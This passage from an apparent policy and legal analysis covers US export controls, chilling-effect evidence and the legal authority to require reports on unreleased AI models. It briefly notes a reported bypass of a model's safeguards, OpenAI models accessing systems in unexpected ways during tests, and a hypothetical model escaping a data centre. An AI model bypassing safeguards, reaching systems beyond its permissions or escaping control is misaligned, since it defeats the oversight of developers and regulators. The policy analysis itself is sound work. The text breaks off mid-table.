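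Sharing technology with a foreign employee counts as an export to the country of the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013 but match the current rule on this point, give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom. An American company that shares technology with that person is exporting it to the UK. The rule does not apply to US citizens, green-card holders, or people with refugee or asylum status.

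A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee if the technology is on the Commerce Control List, sending it to the employee's country would require a licence, and no exception applies. BIS stresses that it does not regulate hiring. A company may employ anyone entitled to work in the United States, and the licence concerns only what it then shares with them. But hiring and licensing are hard to separate in practice, because the licence question can come up before the researcher starts work. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that an employer petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether it will need a licence to share technology with the researcher.

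### Why unpublished company research is not exempt

Universities mostly avoid the rule through an exclusion for fundamental research. The exclusion goes back to the early 1980s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology through open science. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the loss. In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it federal policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required controls, the government was to classify the research.

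The EAR apply this policy to results that researchers intend to publish. According to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, the lab's scientists qualify only if they are doing fundamental research, intend to publish it, and have accepted no restrictions on publication or on the citizenship of team members. A sponsor may review a paper to remove its own confidential information, but the exclusion does not apply if the sponsor has a general right to block publication.

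An AI developer that planned to publish a new training method could rely on the exclusion just as a university could. But under a note in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, a company's results become subject to the EAR once it decides to keep them proprietary. Keeping a training method as a trade secret therefore also makes it subject to export rules.

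A company can generally publish its method without a licence, yet it may need one to explain the same method privately to a foreign employee. The current rules restrict publication much less than the encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s, but they help only companies that are willing to give up their secrets. The exclusion for publication also covers only the results of research, so scientists may still need a licence for controlled technology they use in a project, even if they intend to publish everything they find.

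### One training method and five engineers

Suppose Commerce added a method for training AI models to its control list and required a licence to send it to China but not to the UK. A US developer uses the method, keeps it secret, and wants to explain it to a new engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

The method counts as technology because engineers need it to develop the model. The exclusion for fundamental research does not apply, since the developer has decided not to publish. Explaining the method to the engineer at a whiteboard, showing them the source code or sending them a design document would each be a release, so the developer needs a licence first. If the engineer only used the finished model to write unrelated code, that would not normally release the method.

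The answer would change with the engineer's legal status:

| Engineer | Country that counts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | China | Yes |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of the UK | UK | No |
| Person born in China who is now a British citizen | UK | No |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | No |
| Chinese citizen with asylum in the United States | None | No |

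All five engineers could have the same skills and the same family ties to China. The rule uses legal status as a rough proxy for the risk that someone will pass the technology on.

Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials assess for that risk, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. BIS may also expect a technology control plan, a written procedure covering physical security, information security, staff screening and training. While the application is pending, the developer must keep the engineer away from the method, which could mean leaving them out of team meetings. The law firm Miller Chevalier reports in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* that BIS processed applications more slowly on average in 2025 and early 2026.

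An internal AI model can produce controlled information on request, even if no file contains it. Older industries did not have this difficulty. A company that makes jet engines, for example, knows which files contain controlled designs and can log who opens them. Just Security gives the example that testing whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons could release controlled information to the employee running the test. The article recommends that developers log employees' prompts and the models' responses. It also argues that most employees will never need controlled information, so a good plan would limit licences to a few roles.

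### Evidence on chilling effects

Government auditors have often worried that the deemed-export rule was too weak. In 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Commerce Department had approved 822 deemed-export applications in the 2001 fiscal year and rejected three. The GAO criticised Commerce for not monitoring whether companies obeyed their licence conditions.

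Few applications were refused, so the rule seldom led to a formal ban. But the figures leave out companies that never applied, such as those that gave the job to an American to avoid the paperwork. The approval rate could therefore be above 99 per cent even if the rule had a severe chilling effect.

The reaction to a proposed change gives some idea of how researchers regarded the rule. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that the rule take account of an employee's country of birth, which would have required a licence for the British citizen in the table. The department asked for comments in 2005 and received more than 300, many of them critical ones from universities. It dropped the idea in 2006.

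Commerce then appointed the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin. The committee's 2007 report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization*, concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose well. It proposed protecting a shorter list of technologies more strongly and considering more of a person's foreign ties than their latest passport. The testimony the committee gathered from companies, universities and security officials is good evidence that people found the rule confusing and expensive. However, people with complaints had the most reason to testify, and the committee did not measure how much research they had given up.

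Two reports from the National Academies have a similar limitation, because both considered visa policy alongside export controls. *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) drew on regional meetings with researchers and officials and supported keeping the exclusion for fundamental research. *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) argued that controls designed for the Cold War were harming both American science and national security. For a foreign scientist who chose a job in Canada in 2005, months of waiting for a US visa might have mattered more than any rule about technology.

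The data are better in biology, where two US laws restricted who could handle "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, and required laboratories to register and staff to pass background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) compares the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 to look for damage to research.

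They found that the number of papers increased, as did the number of authors and the rate at which new authors joined. But the cost of research, measured by the number of papers per million dollars of US funding, rose roughly two- to fivefold.

Compliance work could explain part of that increase, but so could the government's much higher spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories that receive a lot of new money may spend it on buildings and training long before they publish anything. The funding also makes the growth in papers hard to interpret, because it may have hidden a chilling effect from the new rules.

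One of the study's smaller findings looks more like a chilling effect. Co-authorship between American and foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but fell in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The strictest rules largely did not apply to that anthrax research, so American scientists may have dropped foreign partners they could lawfully have kept. They may also have had other reasons, such as new grants that favoured American partners.

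In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities about their fears. They ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022, at the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. Many of the programme's cases against academics were about failing to disclose links with China rather than spying.

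In the survey, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research in the United States, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. One common reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms. Applying for a grant is lawful, so this closely fits the definition of a chilling effect.

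The survey cannot show how much of this fear the China Initiative caused. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists from other backgrounds. It also took place during the pandemic, when many Asian Americans faced hostility. Xie and colleagues found in publication records that more scientists of Chinese origin were moving from the United States to China, but better jobs and funding in China could explain some of those moves.

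Dias and colleagues measured what scientists published, while Xie and colleagues measured what they felt and intended. The findings do not contradict each other, because a field can publish more papers while some of its members are afraid. Both studies concern mainly academic research, and neither tests the deemed-export rule or provides a figure that anyone could apply to an AI company. They support the limited claim that security rules can make research more expensive and discourage lawful activity, especially when scientists fear personal punishment.

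AI developers would be exposed to such an effect. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of some AI models to the export control list. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence to send their weights anywhere in the world. The rule exempted openly published weights.

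The rule could have created serious problems for foreign researchers who work directly with model weights, but it exempted some employees. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the controls did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in a favoured group of countries. Foreign staff at American developers would have benefited only if that group included the United States. Excluding it would have been strange, because a Chinese engineer at a British company would then have had easier access to American weights than a Chinese engineer at the company that made them. Contractors and short-term visitors could still have needed licences.

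Commerce had made a similar choice a month earlier. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes new limits on sending technology for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to China and some other countries. The limits did not cover deemed exports. Regulators can therefore stop technology from leaving the country without restricting which employees may work on it.

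In practice, the control on weights never applied to foreign staff. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had only stopped enforcing it, although many people had described the announcement as a rescission.

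Commerce rescinded the rule in November 2026, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the category for model weights was removed from the control list on 19 November. For the previous 18 months, a cautious company lawyer had to advise on a rule that was still law but that the government had promised not to enforce. Such uncertainty could discourage lawful work, though none of these sources reports that it did.

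### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The next export control on AI did apply to foreign staff. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public model, built on Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees".

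The government acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in narrow circumstances and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

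Commerce withdrew the order in two steps. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce sent a second letter on 26 June exempting Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic's foreign staff had needed a licence for Mythos 5 for 14 days and for Fable 5 for 18. For the last four days, they could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards.

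The order went much further than the ordinary deemed-export rule, under which the need for a licence depends on the technology and the employee's country. Under that rule, a company can often share technology with a Canadian engineer without the licence it would need for a Chinese engineer, but the order applied to both. It also treated access to a model over a network as an export. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that a bill before Congress would give it new power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

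From the public accounts alone, employees with green cards could not have been sure whether the order applied to them. Green-card holders do not normally count as foreign persons under the EAR, but Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, described the affected staff as "non-citizen employees", which would include people with green cards.

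The order restricted internal use for some employees because of their nationality. Whether it also had a chilling effect is less clear. Kahn quotes a prediction by Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Marcus made the prediction within hours of the announcement, before anyone could have observed such departures. Just Security cites a news report that the letter revived industry-wide fears of a crackdown on foreign AI researchers. According to the same report, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

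Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model to about 20 approved partners, which restricted outside customers rather than its foreign staff. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI companies were afraid to press the White House for clearer rules in case it retaliated with export controls. Its sources were industry representatives, some of them anonymous, who wanted a formal process and so had a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, the fear is plausible when one letter can shut down a company's main product within hours.

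### Where the comparison with reporting breaks down

A duty to report internal use does not limit who may take part in research. Suppose the Chinese engineer in the earlier example worked on a model covered by California's SB 53. The engineer could keep working on it while the developer prepared its risk summary for the state, and the developer would not need to check the engineer's nationality. The most damaging effects of deemed-export rules, such as delayed access and exclusion from a team, are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a reporting duty.

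The evidence on burden and fear is more relevant. Researchers will have to spend some time preparing reports. The anthrax and Ebola figures are a poor guide to how much, because select-agent rules also required background checks and secure laboratories. A quarterly summary is a far smaller burden, particularly for the large developers that have to file it.

Unclear wording could do more harm than the paperwork. SB 53 does not define "extensive" internal use, so a cautious developer might keep an experiment small to avoid crossing the threshold. Charnock and colleagues fear that disclosure may also encourage developers to examine their models less closely. If so, developers would do less of the safety research that legislators want to promote.

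The two systems also punish different people. A person who wilfully violates US export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, while SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation against large frontier developers. An engineer who makes a mistake in a risk assessment might worry about being blamed at work, but would not face prosecution under the reporting provisions. The scientists in the 2021–22 survey had more to fear, because they signed their own grant forms and had seen prosecutors charge colleagues over disclosures.

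A reporting law would come closer to their situation if it made individual researchers certify forecasts about risk and threatened them with criminal charges for errors. Legislators could avoid this by placing the duty on the company and excusing good-faith mistakes. They could also let developers ask the regulator in advance whether a planned use counts as extensive. Employers can similarly ask BIS which country counts under the export rules when a foreign employee's status is uncertain.

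A developer can report roughly how many people have access to a model without revealing anything about any individual. If a regulator asked for their names and nationalities, though, the developer might worry about how the list would look and give the next sensitive project to a US citizen.

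## Who has the legal power to regulate in-house development

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and no US statute plainly gives any agency power over a model that its developer has not released. An agency that tried to regulate internal AI use would probably face the argument that it had exceeded its authority. The Anthropic customer who sued over the June 2026 export order made that argument against the Commerce Department.

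Some agencies can regulate particular uses of AI, such as in medical devices or aircraft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on AI more generally, but it sets voluntary standards and cannot penalise a company that ignores them. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no existing agency could restrict frontier AI at the development stage.

### How courts read an agency's powers

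Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

Herring companies objected to a rule that made them pay for observers on their fishing boats. The statute let the government require observers but did not clearly specify who should pay for them in that fishery. The Supreme Court held that judges must use independent judgement to decide what a statute allows, and sent the dispute back to the lower courts. A law that let an agency place inspectors inside AI developers without specifying who pays them would raise much the same question.

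*Loper Bright* still leaves agencies considerable discretion. The Court accepted that Congress may expressly delegate to an agency the power to define a term or fill in the details of a statutory scheme, or may give it flexibility through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides the limits of the agency's discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Judges still defer to agencies on findings of fact, and they may give weight to an agency's legal views that are thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

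If a statute required companies to report "dangerous AI systems" to the Commerce Department, and Commerce interpreted this to include models used only in-house, a court would decide for itself whether that interpretation was correct. If the statute instead covered "frontier models, as the Secretary of Commerce defines them, including models the developer has not released", the court would mainly check that the Secretary's definition was reasonable and within the limits Congress had set.

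The major questions doctrine makes vague wording riskier because it requires an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to justify a plan that would have shifted electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court found that wording too vague to support a plan that could restructure the energy market.

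Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a federal approval scheme for AI models would raise a major question, partly because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. That seems right for a licensing scheme, but the argument is weaker against a reporting duty, because the few companies filing quarterly reports could still build whatever they like. A challenger could answer that courts consider how much power an agency claims as well as how it first uses it. An agency that could demand any information about AI research under a general statute would be claiming broad power.

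Two other Supreme Court decisions from 2024 affect an agency's ability to enforce its rules. In the first, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. Companies usually have six years to bring such a suit, and the Court held that this period starts when the rule first injures the company. If an agency issued a reporting rule in 2027 and a new developer first had to comply in 2034, that developer could sue until 2040.

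In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a fund manager for fraud in a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that the manager had a right to a jury, so the agency had to sue in federal court. A developer accused of lying in a risk report could make a similar argument, because the charge resembles ordinary fraud. The argument is less certain for a late report, because the common law never punished anything like it. The Court left in place a 1977 decision that allowed an agency to impose penalties itself for breaches of new workplace-safety rules.

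### The 2024 proposal to require reports on training runs

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful AI. In September 2024, BIS, the Commerce bureau that also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. This was the closest the federal government came to a binding duty to report on unreleased models.

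A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it had done, or planned to do within six months, either of two things:

- train an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations
- acquire or develop a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered the company's training activities, its protection of model weights and the results of its safety tests, and could also have covered other information about a model's reliability or risks to national security. Because training was enough to trigger the duty, the rule would have reached models that never left the company. The rule was less explicit about how employees used those models, but BIS could probably have asked about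 that as part of the information on reliability or national security risks.

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. The section lets the President require any person to submit reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It also covers information needed "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. The section also mentions inspecting premises, but BIS proposed only reports.

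The government had a respectable case. The Court in *Loper Bright* treated "appropriate" as one sign of delegated discretion, and Commerce had long used the same section to survey industries that supply the armed forces. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. BIS argued that the armed forces would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply reliable and secure ones.

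Critics could reply that the information has to help administer this Act, which is mostly about supply. Asking whether a company can protect its model weights fits that purpose, since a stolen or sabotaged model could harm the armed forces, but asking whether a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen is closer to public-safety regulation. The term "industry study" also suggests a survey with an end, whereas the proposed duty would have recurred every quarter indefinitely.

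Mark and Scher are sceptical of using the Act to regulate AI. They see it as a way to obtain materials in an emergency, whereas Biden's order aimed to prevent future dangers. They add that a power to secure supplies is a poor basis for restricting them. They mainly object to using the Act for a scheme to approve or block models. They accept that it might support compulsory reports on large training runs, and that a court might uphold more than that, but they consider the litigation risk too high for Congress to rely on the Act.

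No court settled the argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Commerce never finalized the proposed rule. California later used the same training threshold in SB 53.

### Voluntary review and the September accord

The Trump administration has since tried to obtain information about unreleased models by agreement. On 2 June 2026, the President signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

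The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The framework could therefore give officials access to an in-house model, but the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a company that intended to keep a model for its own research would have no release date.

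The order cites no specific statute as its authority, only the Constitution and the laws of the United States. That is enough for a genuinely voluntary programme, because the government generally needs no special legal authority to ask a company for help. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

Whether companies can really refuse is disputed. The Center for American Progress, a frequent opponent of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that events since the order amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce sent Anthropic its export order. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, and in July the administration approved a wider release.

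OpenAI might have agreed anyway, so the sequence does not prove that it acted out of fear. If the government did apply informal pressure, a company would struggle to challenge it in court, because federal courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and changes someone's legal rights or duties. A company that accepts a request has received no such decision.

Six companies took on further commitments in the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, so the companies and the administration agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them for the signatories, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,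 OpenAI and SpaceX:

| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

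These commitments bear on internal use more directly than the June order does. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models did access systems in unexpected ways during the July tests. However, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

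Voluntary commitments avoid the question of legal authority as long as companies keep them. If Meta had no auditor on 1 January, no agency could fine it under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which might include a broken public promise. But it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few consumers choose a product because of how its maker supervises unreleased models. The government could also threaten to withhold contracts or impose export controls, but a company could argue that Congress did not intend those powers for this purpose.

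Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. An agency that tried to do so under current law would face the same objections as the 2024 proposal. Its case would be harder to make, because Section 705 covers reports and inspections and does not obviously let the government require a company to hire auditors or convene a board committee.

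Even a voluntary programme may need help from Congress. The June order led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. According to *Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy, participants appear to rely on a 2015 law that protects them from liability. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official had acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

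### A framework that only some companies have read

The administration completed its review framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as applying to models whose developers do not release their code. Open-source companies may therefore have had less need to see it, but that would not explain why smaller companies with closed models were left out.

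Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request on 7 August for the framework, the names of the participants, and any records that identified the government's legal authority. It sued four federal agencies on 1 September. The lawsuit concerns access to records, so a victory would not strike down the framework, but it might give someone else the information to challenge it.

In September, the two sides reached an agreement in the case, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government then withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Another was a May draft of an executive order on AI security that discussed legal authority. Government lawyers had evidently considered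 the question of legal authority, but the public cannot read their conclusions.

The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified information. But Protect Democracy cites an official who told Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified some of it later, or the official may have been mistaken. The government also invoked Exemption 5, which covers privileged communications within the government. That exemption is hard to claim for text that officials have shared with private companies, although the version they shared may differ from the one they withheld.

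Secrecy matters legally because people are entitled to fair notice of the rules they must follow. Under the Freedom of Information Act, if an agency fails to publish a rule or general policy that it must publish in the Federal Register, it cannot use the text against anyone who lacked actual and timely notice. A company that attended the August briefings might count as having notice. If the provision covers voluntary schemes, a start-up that did not attend could not be punished for ignoring the framework.

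The start-up could still lose customers in practice if it delayed a planned launch after learning at the last minute that officials expected 30 days with the model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The law firm also expects the voluntary terms to become a standard that other companies feel obliged to meet.

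The government has a good reason to keep parts of the test secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass them. That does not justify hiding the procedure, because the government could publish the steps, the deadlines and the right to appeal while keeping the questions classified. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish.

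### What states can do

State legislatures have general power to protect public health and safety, so California did not need permission from Congress to pass SB 53. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal law on federal agencies, so it does not govern how state courts review state agencies. The right to a jury in *Jarkesy* does not bind state courts either, and California's attorney general has to sue in court for penalties under SB 53 in any case. But a valid federal law can preempt, or override, a state law, and the Constitution limits how far a state may burden interstate commerce.

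Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily preempted certain state AI laws. The White House's national policy framework (2026) was still a proposal in July, and SB 53 remains in force.

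The President cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone. The December 2025 order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws. The commission would first need to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers, but its main statute concerns communications by wire and radio. The doctrines that protect developers from overreach by federal agencies would therefore also help states defend their reporting laws.

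Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as limiting how far states can burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. A state law that favours local companies over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid, but the three frontier AI laws do not do this. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a neutral law can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

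The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and ruled that a state law is not invalid merely because it changes how people behave elsewhere. A developer objecting to the cost of a few reports would have a much weaker case than the farmers, who said they would have to rebuild their barns.

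Different state rules do not necessarily add much burden. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines for incident reports by meeting the shortest, 72 hours. The burden would be more serious if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited.

Internal use gives developers one argument that the pork farmers lacked. The law the farmers challenged covered pork sold in California. If a developer trained a model in Texas and only its Texas employees used it, California would be regulating conduct that took place entirely elsewhere. The *Ross* majority distinguished an earlier case about a law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. New York has reduced the risk of such a challenge by covering only models with some connection to the state. California could defend SB 53 most easily against the many developers that have their headquarters there. Against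 the Texas company, it would have to argue that a model that escaped from a Texas data centre could harm Californians.

### Writing a federal law that would survive

Congress could settle the question of authority with a new statute. Mark and Scher say that the statute need not list every measure, but must make clear that the measures fall within the agency's power. Congress also has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a lenient standard that the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law that authorised reports on specified risks from internal use would be fairly secure, but an instruction to "make AI safe" would invite litigation.

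In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology shows how much regulation depends on definitions by examining OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law based on the three state laws. The blueprint would require companies to evaluate "severe risk" without defining it. It would also require them to track progress towards AI that improves itself, though there is no agreed way to measure that progress. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

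A reporting statute could deal with most of the objections in a few clauses. The wording in this table is illustrative:

| Clause | Dispute it would prevent |
|---|---|
| "The agency may require reports on models used by their developer, whether or not released" | Whether the law reaches in-house models |
| "The agency shall define extensive internal use by rule, considering access, autonomy and computing power" | Whether a court should substitute its own definition |
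| "Any challenge to a rule must begin within 60 days of publication" | Lawsuits by new companies many years later |
| "The agency shall seek penalties in federal court" | Whether the company was entitled to a jury |
| "State reporting laws remain in force until federal rules take effect" | Whether any law applies in the meantime |

The 60-day limit would still leave some legal risk. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a company sued under a law can usually dispute an agency's reading of that law, even after the deadline for challenging it has passed. Congress would have to rule out that defence expressly, and courts might question whether that was fair to a company that did not exist when the deadline passed.

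A secure statute could still produce rules too slowly. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps for an important federal rule. The White House budget office may take 90 days to review the draft. The public then has at least 30 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule. The budget office may take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps take 210 to 360 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments.

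If an agency had sent a draft rule to the White House on 1 February 2026, the shortest of those timetables would have ended on 30 August. Over roughly the same period, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's AI research to leading about a quarter of it. A definition of extensive use that seemed sensible in February might have covered most of the company's work by the time it took effect.

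The Paperwork Reduction Act can add to the delay, because it requires an agency to get the budget office's approval before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher estimate that approval can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Their total leaves out the budget office's 60-day review. An agency can run part of this process alongside the rulemaking. It probably could not avoid the process on the grounds that there are only about five frontier developers, since the budget office's regulations presume that questions aimed at most of an industry reach ten.

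Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and courts accepted this for a 2003 rule that let the government revoke pilots' licences on security grounds. But a court struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport partly because health officials had not justified using the same exception. Khan gives a reason to keep public comment even if Congress could abolish it. An agency that often rewrites its rules will hear most from the companies it regulates, and open consultation makes it harder for them to shape the rules unobserved.

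Preemption makes any delay matter more. If Congress cancelled the state laws on 1 January 2027 and the agency began its rulemaking the same day, developers might have no binding duty to report on internal use until at least the end of July, and perhaps until late December. Khan considers this gap the most serious risk in OpenAI's plan, because legislators can write a preemption clause in an afternoon, while the tests and standards that would replace the state laws may take years.

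Congress could shorten the wait by putting the first duties in the statute itself, as California did. SB 53 took effect without a long rulemaking because the legislature chose the threshold, the contents of the reports and the deadlines. But California's technology department can only recommend changes to the law's main definitions, so the legislature has to pass another bill whenever the computing threshold goes out of date.

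## Security risks of giving outsiders access

An agency with clear legal authority to collect reports on internal AI use may still fail to keep them safe. Each extra copy of a document can be stolen, and each inspector's account gives hackers another way in. Villasenor told Congress in 2025 that a government database of AI companies' security measures would have been a prime target for state-sponsored hackers. He was describing the reports required under President Biden's 2023 order, which covered how companies protect model weights and where they keep large computing clusters. Hackers could have used stolen reports to break into the companies.

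A regulator that collects reports from several developers also concentrates the risk of a leak. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of losing their internal-use reports to hackers, and all five send copies to an agency with the same 2 per cent chance. If the break-ins are independent, each developer's risk rises to just under 4 per cent. The chance of all five developers' reports leaking in the same year rises far more, from about 3 in a billion to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and 2 per cent is probably too low for the agency, because hackers would work harder for five companies' secrets than for one.

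An outside evaluator can also become a hub with access to several developers' models. Charnock and colleagues note that METR was able to use the strongest in-house models of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for one risk report in 2026.

### What a leak would cost

The damage depends mainly on what leaks. This table runs from the most harmful material to the least:

| Material | Who would want it | What they could do with it | How long the danger lasts |
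|---|---|---|---|
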